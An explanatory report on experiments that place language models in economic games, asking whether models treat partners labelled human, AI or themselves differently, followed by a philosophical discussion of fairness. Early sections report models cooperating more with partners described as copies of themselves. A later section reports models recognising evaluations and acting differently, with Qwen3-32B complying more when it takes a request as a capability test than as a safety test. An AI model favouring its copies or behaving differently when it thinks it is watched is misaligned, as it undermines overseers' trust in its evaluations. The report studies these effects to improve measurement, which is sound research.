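In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) compared two labels for a model's partner, "another AI agent" and the model's own name. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both models received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The multiplier was 1.6, as in the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, but with only two players, each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player.

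In half of the games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. They also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows how naming the model as its own opponent changed its average contribution when both players had the same instruction.

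| Model | Prioritise collective welfare | Rules only | Maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |

The name had little effect on models that received only the rules, raised contributions from those told to be selfish and lowered them from those told to be cooperative. If the models were only favouring copies of themselves, contributions should have risen in every column. Long and Teplica suggest that the cooperative models may have become wary of defection. Or the name may merely have weakened the effect of the instruction. Contributions from models told to be selfish start low, so they have more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse is true for models told to be cooperative.

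In a second version, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped reminding the models each round who they were playing. The corresponding changes were then at most 0.7 points, and some reversed direction. In a third version, each model actually played with three copies of itself, for 50 games per condition. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told the other players' name. Being told the name made no significant difference to GPT-4o's contributions under any instruction.

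None of the games named a different model as the partner, so GPT-4o may have responded to what it had learned about GPT-4o, or to having a named opponent at all, without treating the partner as a copy of itself. None of the games described the partner as human either, so the results can't show whether the models prefer copies to people.

Newer models often cooperate with a partner that the prompt describes as similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

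Six models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six had reached full cooperation by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest, although the pattern looks like loyalty to copies. With the payoffs that Karpus and colleagues used, players get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. Many models treated the similarity score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. At 80% similarity, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 points, while defecting is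 worth 30 because the partner defects either way. At 40%, cooperating is worth only 28 points, so the same calculation favours defection.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since a player's choice doesn't cause the partner to make the same one. Either way, the reasoning doesn't require concern for the partner. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the partner was the same model.

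However, the calculation doesn't fully explain the cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated at high scores when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random sequences, which don't predict how a partner will play. A dictator game would test favouritism better, because it removes the selfish reason to be nice to a copy.

### What "another player" means to a model

Many experiments leave the partner unnamed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with "another player". Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Researchers who add human or AI labels to such a game need to account for these differences. GPT-5 Nano, for example, could hardly cooperate less with a partner labeled as an AI, so a null result from it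 would be weak evidence that the label has no effect.

A model probably takes an unnamed player to be human. Most writing about economic games describes human players, and "another player" is typical of instructions for human participants. The conformity experiment is also evidence for this, since the rate without labels (13.3%) was closer to the rate for humans (11.8%) than to the rate for AIs (17.4%). Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models may already have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

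The researchers also offer a different explanation. When they assigned models to an arbitrary blue group and the wrong answers came from a green group, conformity fell to 4.2%. Human participants were also outsiders, but labelling them as human did not produce this fall, perhaps because training had taught the models to defer to people. If so, the similarity between the human and unlabelled results could be a coincidence. The prompts with human and AI labels also told the model that it was an AI assistant, while the unlabelled prompts did not.

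A model might also confuse an unnamed partner with the person who wrote the prompt. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked that "the human" had repeated the rules. If a model mistakes its partner for the user, it may be generous because it is trying to be helpful.

The most direct way to find out what a model assumes about an unnamed partner is to run the same game with the partner described as a human, an AI or just "another player", and compare the gifts. If the model gives $5 to a human, $3 to an AI and $4.80 to "another player", it is probably treating the unnamed player as human. An average of $4 would be harder to interpret, but the individual gifts could help. A mixture of $3 and $5 would suggest that the model sometimes assumes an AI and sometimes a human, while a steady $4 would suggest that it assumes neither. This method can't work for a model that treats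 humans and AIs alike.

Researchers could also ask the model, after it has chosen, how likely it is that the partner was human. But the question might prompt it to consider something that played no part in its choice, and the betting experiment shows that models' statements and choices can differ. If researchers can inspect the model's internal activity, they could instead train a classifier to tell from that activity whether a prompt names a human or an AI, then apply the classifier to prompts that name neither. They would need to test it on prompts that identify the partner in other words, to make sure that it hasn't merely learned to detect the words "human" and "AI".

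## Stable disposition or prompt artefact? Testing partner labels in language models

A language model may give more to "a human" than to "an AI" because it has a stable disposition to favour people. Here, a stable disposition means only a regular pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The gap may instead be a prompt artefact, meaning that it comes from the wording of the prompt rather than from any such disposition.

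A single gap in a single game fits both explanations, but they predict different results when the researcher changes something else.

| Change to the experiment | Stable disposition | Prompt artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | The gap keeps its direction and roughly its size | The gap shrinks, vanishes or reverses |
| Use a new game with the same reason to favour one partner | The model favours the same partner | The model has no consistent favourite |
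| State facts that the label might imply, such as who gets the money | A gap remains | The gap may vanish |
| Give the choice real consequences | The model favours the same partner | The gap may exist only in the written exercise |

The new game has to be one in which the disposition would affect the model's behaviour. If a model offers AIs less only because it predicts they will accept less, that reason does not apply in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer.

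Many results will fall somewhere between a stable disposition and a prompt artefact. When Long and Teplica reworded their public goods game, the effect of telling a model that it was playing against itself became much smaller. The effect therefore looks like an artefact, but the researchers had changed more than the wording, so the wording may not be the only cause of the drop.

### How much the wording matters

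Einwiller and colleagues designed their dictator-game experiment to address this problem. They wrote ten neutral versions of an instruction to split $10 with another participant and gave each version to eight models ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Some were a single short sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant," and others were the long prompts used in commercial chatbots.

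The models most often split the money equally, and switching between the short system prompts usually made little difference. But the long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini much more generous, while Claude's long prompt did not. Gemini also gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

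The experiment used older models and did not vary who the recipient was, but it still suggests that a gap between human and AI partners under one system prompt might not appear under another. A consistent equal split is also hard to interpret, because the model may treat all partners alike or "half each" may just be its stock answer to questions about dividing money.

Models show the same sensitivity in other tasks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) neutrally paraphrased questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight. The paraphrases significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models and pushed different models in opposite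 directions, so wording that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another.

Very regular answers can also come from a single prompt wording. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT models predicted how named people would respond in the ultimatum game. Every prompt used the same template, filled with one of 10,000 pairs of names, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang. The most capable model used for this game predicted that men would accept $2 out of $10 from women 60% of the time, and that women would accept the same offer from men 20% of the time. Pairs of names that made acceptance more likely for one low offer also did so for the other low offers, with correlations above 0.9.

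The names had a systematic effect within that template. But every prompt used the same sentences, so the correlations can't show whether a 40-point gap would persist if the game were described differently. The model was also predicting what fictional people would do, which is a different task from making its own choices in the game.

### What else a label can change

A label can affect a model's choice by cueing published findings. Many papers report that people reject fewer low offers from computers than from people, and a model trained on those papers may reproduce the result when a prompt mentions $10, a proposer and a computer. Lin lists such contamination among the main threats to psychological research on language models. To guard against it, Aher and colleagues created new versions of three other classic experiments they simulated, but left the ultimatum game in its familiar form.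 A researcher could disguise the game as, for example, two workshops dividing the hours on a shared machine.

Labels also lead a model to assume facts that the prompt doesn't state. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini act as a shopper and varied the price of a product, intending to change nothing else. They then asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product.

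This distorted the results. Purchases by about 1,000 human participants fell as prices rose, but the simulated purchases rose at first and fell only at higher prices. This may be because the model associated low prices with other differences in the shop or the product.

The word "human" could similarly suggest someone who needs the money, and "AI" could suggest that nobody will spend it. The model would then be responding to an assumption about who benefits. That response could be stable across paraphrases, so passing the rewording test is not enough to show a disposition toward humans or AIs as such.

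### When a model recognises a test

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to split $100 with an unnamed stranger, so a model may well identify the request as a test. Adding realistic detail might not help much. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' recognition of tests depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is.

Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

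A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks, and its answers are a poor guide to whether it has. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real conversations in all six models they examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal activity barely predicted which answers would show such a sign.

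Some of this recognition may just be sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score among their open models was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, and several good detectors fell to about chance. Models may still recognise economic games as tests, however, because the usual game prompt also has a test-like format.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself create a partner effect. If a model gives $1 more whenever it notices a test, and notices equally often with both labels, the gap between human and AI partners stays the same. Recognition can hide a real gap if it makes the model split the money equally every time, or create a false one if the label changes what the model thinks the tester wants. For example, the model might infer from "human" that the researcher is checking its kindness to people, and from "AI"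 that the researcher is checking whether AIs collude.

Some evidence suggests that the purpose a model attributes to a test matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated it as a test of its safety limits. This is a correlation, and the requests had nothing to do with sharing money, but a similar difference in a dictator game could easily be larger than the partner effect under study.

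A model may also treat its partner as fictional. This may be more likely with a human partner, because a researcher can easily supply another AI, while a person waiting to receive $5 from a chatbot is less believable. If the model treats only the human partner as a character in an exercise, the experiment will provide little evidence about how it treats people.

### A test in five steps

The following design would separate most of these explanations.

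1. Vary the label, the chooser and the beneficiary independently. Suppose the model is the responder in an ultimatum game. The proposer is a human or an AI, the offer is the proposer's choice or a random draw, and the proposer's share goes to a particular person or to nobody. That makes eight versions. If the gap between labels vanishes once the same person receives the money, the label had been standing in for the beneficiary. A dictator game needs only four versions, because the recipient chooses nothing.

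2. Add a placebo label that should have no bearing on fairness. The partner could be "the player in room 12" in some prompts and "the player in room 14" in others. If changing the room moves the average gift by 4 points, a 5-point gap between "human" and "AI" is unimpressive. It also helps to run exactly the same prompt twice. Nayan and colleagues did this with harmless requests and found an average difference of only 0.14 percentage points, so random variation could not explain the larger effects in their experiment.

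3. Write many paraphrases before looking at any gifts, and use each one with both labels. Aher and colleagues revised their prompts only until the models reliably gave usable answers, and tested their hypotheses afterwards. This keeps researchers from settling on whichever wording gives the result they hoped for.

4. Ask the model whom it thinks it is facing, who will receive the money and whether the game is real. These questions should come after the choice, in a separate copy of the conversation, with open questions first. Li and colleagues point out that asking a model about tests may itself prompt it to see one. Asking why the model chose as it did is less useful. In an older experiment with GPT-3.5, Henry (2024), in *Prompting Fairness*, told the model that the recipient was a millionaire. It gave less than half of its $100 in 14 of 20 rounds, and then denied that the recipient's wealth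 had affected its decision.

5. Repeat the comparison in a task with real effects. An agent that schedules jobs on a company's computers could receive two equally urgent requests, one from an employee and one from another agent, with too little capacity for both. The researchers would record how it actually divides the capacity. Writing "this is real" in a prompt is no substitute, since that sentence is one more piece of wording. When Nayan and colleagues described harmful requests as part of a real situation, compliance fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and announcing that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8.

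The first step may give a fact extra weight just by putting it in the prompt. When Gui and Toubia stated a competing product's price, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that real shoppers follow less strictly. Researchers should therefore compare versions that name a beneficiary with versions that don't.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price was random. This reduced errors in predicting human purchases by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. Their advice makes sense when the model is predicting what people will do. But when the model is itself the player, telling it that the partner label varies at random would reveal what the researcher is testing.

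### Why 1,000 answers may be too few

Suppose a model divides 100 points. The researcher writes 20 paraphrases for each label and takes the average gift for each paraphrase. Across paraphrases, the gifts average 45 to "a human" and 40 to "an AI", with a standard deviation of 8 for each label. The standard error of the 5-point difference is

√(8²/20 + 8²/20) ≈ 2.5

The gap is about two standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 10 points, so the evidence for a partner effect is borderline.

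Suppose the researcher instead uses a single pair of prompts and collects 1,000 answers to each. The averages are again 45 and 40, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is √(8²/1,000 + 8²/1,000), or about 0.36, so the same 5-point gap is 14 standard errors from zero and looks certain.

The measured gap is certain only for those two prompts. If the true average gap across all wordings is 5 points and the two wordings vary independently, about a third of pairs of wordings would show the model giving more to the AI. Collecting another 1,000 answers from the same two prompts would not reveal this.

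*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares such errors to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which researchers ignore that their materials are only a sample of those they could have used. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns more generally against counting related answers as independent observations. The problem may get worse as models improve. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes research in which more capable models give less varied answers. If the standard deviation within each prompt fell from 8 to 2, the 5-point gap would be 56 standard errors from zero, but there would be no more evidence about other wordings than before.

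More paraphrases would help, but with separate wordings for each label, the researcher would need about 40 per label for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. Using the same paraphrases for both labels is usually more efficient, because a wording that raises gifts to humans will often raise gifts to AIs as well, and subtracting one gift from the other removes this shared effect. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error with 20 pairs is 5/√20, or about 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point gap clearly.

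The test works only if the paraphrases differ substantially. Twenty sentences that differ by a comma will produce a small standard deviation and false confidence in the result.

### People respond to wording too

This may seem to hold models to a stricter standard than people. The human experiments also changed a few words in the instructions, and many used a single script. People fill in missing facts too, as von Schenk's participants did when the instructions didn't say who would receive the machine's money.

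An experiment with 1,000 people and one set of instructions gives a precise estimate of the gap in how people treat human and machine partners under those instructions, but other instructions might produce a different gap. The evidence on human players is stronger than the results of any single experiment because many research teams have written their own instructions and run different games.

A thousand people each bring their own history to a sentence, so one person's odd reading has little effect on the average, whereas one model can repeat the same odd reading in all 1,000 answers. Human participants also exist before the experiment starts, as Gui and Toubia point out. Random assignment gives both groups similar ages, incomes and beliefs on average, and the partner label can't change any of these. If a prompt asks a model to play an unspecified participant, changing the partner's label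 may also change the participant that the model portrays.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) cites evidence that models are sensitive to wording in ways that people are not, and argues that a model could reproduce an effect by reacting to surface features without representing the idea behind it. If a person accepts $2 from a computer after rejecting it from a stranger, we can usually assume that they understood the difference between the two partners. A model that makes the same choices may be responding to that difference, or only to a change in wording as trivial as "BTC" versus "Bitcoin".

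## Is measured fairness a general ideal or a relation to the partner?

People share less with machines than with one another and exploit them more readily, and in most experiments they also accept worse offers from them. These results can look like proof that the games never measured a general ideal of fairness. The argument has three steps:

1. A general ideal of fairness would make people behave alike whoever the partner is.
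2. People's behaviour changes with the partner.
3. So what the games measure is not a general ideal.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is mostly well supported. A few experiments found hardly any partner effect, and much of the effect in the others came from circumstances that tend to go with a machine partner, such as having no one to receive its money. But even when von Schenk and colleagues gave a machine's money to another participant, people made somewhat fewer generous choices than they did with a human partner. The first premise is weaker, because a general ideal of fairness doesn't have to require people to treat everything alike.

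### Who has a claim

In a dictator game, a player could sincerely believe in equal shares and still keep all $10 when the partner is a machine that gains nothing from money. The player's rule would cover only partners with a claim to a share, just as a teacher who gives every pupil the same amount of time doesn't break her own rule by giving none to the classroom computer.

In the philosopher John Broome's theory, as Wintein and Heilmann (2024) summarize it in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, which is narrower than a reason to help. In an example from Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim to one from a neighbour she has helped before, but very few other people owe her one.

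Wintein and Heilmann illustrate the formula with a man who owes $20 to one person and $60 to another but has only $40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so he should pay the same fraction of each debt, which means $10 and $30.

In most dictator games neither player has earned the money, so it is natural to assume equal claims. If the partner's claim is w times as strong as the dictator's, the partner's fair share of the sum is

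w / (1 + w)

A dictator who applies the same rule to both partners should give half to a stranger with an equal claim (w = 1) and nothing to a machine with no claim (w = 0).

But this defence can excuse almost any behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes an experiment by Ben-Ner and Kramer in which people divided $10 with different kinds of human partner. They gave $4.91 on average to relatives, $3.40 to collaborators, $2.49 to neutral partners and $1.99 to competitors. All of these gifts are fair if a relative's claim is nearly as strong as the dictator's, a competitor's is about a quarter as strong, and the others fall suitably in between. Piller acknowledges that Broome has no complete theory of where claims come from, so nothing in the formula rules these values out. But if we set the strength of the claims after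 seeing the gifts, we are no longer testing whether people follow the ideal.

Broome lists needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the possible sources of claims. A debt of gratitude depends on what has happened between two people, so a general principle can take relational facts into account. The disagreement is about which facts create a claim. If "being human" is one of them, nobody could distinguish the general ideal from a norm that humans follow among themselves.

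A fair test therefore requires settling the list in advance. Suppose a partner has an equal claim whenever a person will receive the partner's money. Broome's formula then predicts equal generosity toward a person and toward a machine with a human payee, and none toward a machine without one. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, the gap between a human partner and a machine without a payee was 21 percentage points. The formula explains the roughly 15 points that came from having a payee, but not the remaining 6 or so.

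Broome's theory also gives a responder a reason to reject a low offer. He thinks an outcome is perfectly fair to people with equal claims when they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 replaces an unfair 8/2 split with a fair 0/0. If the proposer is a machine and nobody receives its share, the responder is the only person with a claim, so there is no unfairness to correct and she should take the $2.

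Wintein and Heilmann object that fairness isn't only about comparing people. In their example, Anna and Beta worked on a project worth $20, Anna for one day a week and Beta for three, so Anna's fair share is $5 and Beta's is $15. But the pair also has a joint claim to the whole $20, and giving both of them nothing would wrong them. Wintein and Heilmann call this joint claim absolute and give it priority over dividing the money in the right proportions.

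If the two players in an ultimatum game have an absolute claim to the $10, fairness requires the responder to accept $2, because rejecting it wastes money that belongs to them both. That claim is doubtful, since the experimenter promised the money only if they agreed on a split. Still, two responders with the same general ideal of fairness could answer the same offer differently because they disagree about whether the players have this claim.

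Piller also explains that Broome values lotteries because, when two people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, a lottery at least gives them equal chances. A coin toss between 8/2 and 2/8 gives equal chances, while a toss between 8/2 and 5/5 favours the proposer. A responder who cares about equal chances should therefore be more willing to accept 8/2 after the first kind of toss. Güney and Newell's participants rejected 8/2 in 33% of cases after the first kind and 37% after the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Responders seem to have given little credit for equal chances, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

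### Someone to resent

Other theories make fairness depend on the relation between the players. Strawson points out in *Freedom and Resentment* that when someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much if it was an accident, but you resent it more if they did it out of contempt. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will other people show us.

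Strawson describes two ways resentment can become inappropriate. One is an excuse, such as "They left him no alternative". We stop resenting the person for this injury but would still resent him for the next one if he meant it. The other applies to someone like a very young child, whom we don't hold fully responsible in general. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. He says we can negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't reason with him.

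A human proposer whose offer depends on dice has an excuse. A computer is more like the child in Strawson's account, since most people don't think it can show good or ill will. The account therefore predicts less resentment of low offers in both cases. It also predicts less gratitude, and people did return far less to a partner whose gift came from dice. The account might also fit the 21-round game in which people rejected more of an AI's low offers, because someone who takes the objective attitude can still refuse an offer to train the machine.

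This account explains rejections better than gifts. A parent who takes most of a toddler's birthday money treats the toddler unfairly, even though nobody would hold a toddler responsible for much. Someone who can't be held responsible for their actions can still have a claim to a fair share. If people give less to a machine, the reason must be something other than its lack of responsibility, such as a belief that it can't benefit.

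The philosopher Stephen Darwall builds on Strawson with his idea of the "second-person standpoint", the perspective of two agents who recognise each other and "make and acknowledge claims on one another" (Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020, *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*). In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall apply this idea to punishment. They argue that people punish wrongdoers mainly to get them to hold themselves accountable, and that making them suffer isn't enough.

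Dill and Darwall cite an experiment in which participants could punish someone who had treated them unfairly. Participants who punished the offender and then received a message showing that he understood why he deserved it were more satisfied than those who received no such message. Without the message, participants who had punished the offender were no more satisfied than those who hadn't.

On this theory, rejecting a computer's offer is mostly pointless, because the computer can't accept responsibility. A language model can at least write an apology, so researchers could test the theory by telling responders that an AI proposer will reply to a rejection, and seeing whether rejections become more common. Dill and Darwall's review of research on forgiveness suggests that they would only if responders expected the apology to be sincere.

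When a coin toss picked an 8/2 split over 5/5, 37% of responders rejected it, even though they had nobody to hold accountable. This is a problem for Dill and Darwall's accountability theory, but it doesn't refute the theory, which allows for other motives. The need for accountability can then explain only the increase in rejections from 37% to 60% when a person made the choice.

### Fairness among cooperators

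Fairness could also be something that people owe to those they cooperate with. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) says that questions of fairness arise when free people with no authority over one another take part in a joint activity and settle its rules. He assumes that they press competing claims and are similar enough in power that nobody can dominate. They have to propose principles before they know which ones will benefit them, so nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage.

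Rawls doesn't think fairness is whatever people with these motives would bargain for. He criticises the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who have to share playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play anyway, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

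In the ultimatum game, the responder's power to reject an offer is a threat too. A proposer may offer a computer less because he expects it to accept anything, which removes the threat. His higher offer to a person may have been no fairer in Rawls's sense, so lower offers to machines are poor evidence that an ideal of fairness has changed with the partner.

Rawls's account covers some machines. He says the parties can be individuals, associations or nations, and that they see themselves as representing interests that deserve consideration. An AI delegate represents someone's interests, so the person behind it should get the same terms as anyone else. The experiments by de Melo and colleagues and by Godazgar and colleagues suggest that people don't always give a delegate those terms.

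Rawls's account is harder to apply to the dictator game, where one player has all the power and there is almost no joint activity. It does little to explain why people in this game share $2 with a stranger.

David Gauthier gives self-interest a larger role. He delivered the lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) while completing *Morals by Agreement*, which bases morality on terms that rational, self-interested people would accept. Gauthier argues there that it is rational to become someone who keeps to fair terms with others who will do the same, because such people can make profitable agreements that a known cheat can't. This commitment to fair terms doesn't extend to partners who can't be expected to reciprocate.

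Gauthier's theory could include machines if what counts is how a partner behaves. But in the trust game by Karpus and colleagues, people exploited a cooperative AI far more often than a cooperative person. A follower of Gauthier could answer that a bargain has to benefit both sides, and that a machine has nothing to gain. This leads to the same conclusion as Broome's theory about an unpaid machine, but for a different reason.

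A common objection to Gauthier is that infants and severely disabled people may have nothing to offer in a bargain, yet we owe them fair treatment. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, argues that a contract theory doesn't have to exclude everyone who can't make an explicit agreement. That may rid the theory of its worst implications, but it makes the theory less useful here, because if a partner can qualify for fair treatment without being able to bargain, a machine's inability to bargain no longer explains why people treat it differently.

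### Good manners

The economists Colin Camerer and Richard Thaler suggested in 1995 that ultimatum and dictator games reveal more about manners than about altruism. Manners are rules for particular situations. If someone hands you $10 in front of a stranger and asks how much the stranger should get, keeping it all is rude. Strawson notes that much of the benefit of good manners comes from the attitude they show. A machine can't appreciate that attitude, so there is less reason to be polite to it.

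An experiment by Dana and colleagues supports this interpretation. After deciding how to divide $10, dictators could instead leave with $9, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game. Someone who cared only about money would do better to keep all $10, and someone who also cared about the recipient would do better to keep $9 and give away $1. Yet in the second of two studies, 43% of dictators left. When recipients weren't going to learn about the game anyway, only 4% did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Many dictators were apparently willing to pay a dollar to avoid looking stingy.

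This makes the original argument seem less specific to machines. The recipient was always a person, yet behaviour still changed depending on what that person would find out. If any such change proved that people have no general ideal of fairness, we could reach the same conclusion from experiments without computer partners.

But manners don't explain all of the giving, because about 42% of the dictators whose recipients would never know about the game still gave something. They may have wanted to look good to the experimenter or thought it was right to share.

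It is also unclear whether these manners apply outside experiments. In another experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a man at a Las Vegas bus stop gave people casino chips worth $20, explained that he had no time to cash them in, and said they could split them with another man standing nearby. Everyone kept all the chips. If sharing a windfall with a stranger were ordinary politeness, at least some of them should have shared. People may follow a rule that they associate with experiments, which would make it difficult to predict how they will treat people or machines elsewhere.

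### Five cases

These theories are easier to compare when they have to make predictions about the same cases. The table covers two general standards and two relational ones:

- Under outcome equality, players dislike unequal payoffs between people and don't care how they came about.
- Under claims-based fairness, they follow Broome's formula, with equal claims for everyone who will receive money.
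- Under reciprocity, they reward kind choices and punish unkind ones.
- Under group membership, they favour humans over machines.

Each prediction describes how the player's behaviour should differ from the first case, in which a person chooses the offer and receives the money.

| Case | Outcome equality | Claims-based fairness | Reciprocity | Group membership | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
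| A person chooses and gets the money | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point | People share some money and reject many low offers |
| Dice choose, and a person gets the money | No change | No change, unless the dice gave both players equal chances | No rewards or punishments | No change | Falk and colleagues: responses about a quarter as strong |
| A machine chooses, and a person gets the money | No change | No change | Weaker responses if the machine doesn't seem to choose | Harsher, unless the payee counts as the partner | Von Schenk and colleagues: 24% generous choices, compared with 30% |
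| A machine chooses, and nobody gets the money | Share nothing and accept any offer | Share nothing and accept any offer | Weaker responses if the machine doesn't seem to choose | Share less and reject more | Von Schenk and colleagues: 9% generous choices. Fu and colleagues: about as many rejections as with a person |
| A person carries an AI label | No change if the player knows that a person gets paid | No change if the player knows that a person gets paid | No change if the AI seems to choose | Harsher | Godazgar and colleagues: about 15 pence less per round, even for supposed delegates |

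The dice separate reciprocity from outcome equality, and both turn out to be partly right.

Comparing the third and fourth cases shows how much the payee matters. The machine is the same and makes the same choices in both, so reciprocity predicts no difference. People are much less generous when nobody gets the money, which supports outcome equality and claims-based fairness. Rejections fit less well, because both theories predict more of them when the machine's money goes to a person, but Fu and colleagues found fewer.

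The fifth case is the best test of group membership, but only if players know that a person gets paid. Otherwise they cannot tell it from the fourth. The penalty for supposed delegates looks like favouritism toward humans, though some players may not have realised that a person would receive the money.

Group membership explains rejections less well. If people simply disliked machines, they should reject more low offers from machines than from humans, but in most experiments they reject fewer or about the same number.

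None of the five cases distinguishes outcome equality from claims-based fairness, because both imply equal shares when nobody has earned the money. Researchers could separate the two by having the players earn the money first, as Anna and Beta did. If the partner did three quarters of the work, the partner would get $7.50 of the $10 under claims-based fairness and $5 under outcome equality. Researchers could run this game once with a human partner and once with an AI delegate whose principal had done the work, to see whether people recognise the same claim when a machine presents it.

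A sixth case would test the first premise more directly. The partner would be a person whose earnings the experimenter would take back. If people were as ungenerous to this partner as they are to an unpaid machine, their stinginess toward machines would follow from a rule about who benefits. If they were much more generous to the person, the rule would have to depend on the partner being human.

### A different ideal or weaker motivation

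All of these comparisons assume that people act on their ideal of fairness, but people often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one more attractive than the other. In one version, the researchers provided a coin and told participants that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten got the more attractive task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting that task would have been about 1%.

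Most of the participants who flipped the coin had said that flipping it was the right thing to do. They seem to have had an ideal of fairness and ignored it when they lost. When Batson placed a mirror in front of participants in a later version, the results among those who flipped were 50-50. The mirror presumably made their standards harder to ignore without changing what they considered fair.

The presence of a human partner could have the same effect as the mirror. In another of Batson's experiments, 83% of participants who were told to imagine themselves in another person's place gave up an advantage over that person, compared with 38% of those who were not. It is hard to imagine yourself in the place of a computer, and perhaps also in the place of a person the computer represents. A player might think that a partner who is present and one represented by a computer both deserve half,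 and still find it easier to shortchange the latter.

Dill and Darwall make a similar point about anger. Batson and colleagues found that people feel much more outrage at a wrong done to themselves or someone in their group than at one done to a stranger, and concluded that this outrage wasn't really moral. Dill and Darwall reply that wrongs closer to home are more emotionally salient, which affects how strongly people react but not what they are reacting to.

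The norm model from the start of this report shows why gifts alone can't settle this. In that model, a dictator with $10 thinks the partner should get some amount N, and gives

gift = N − 1/(2γ)

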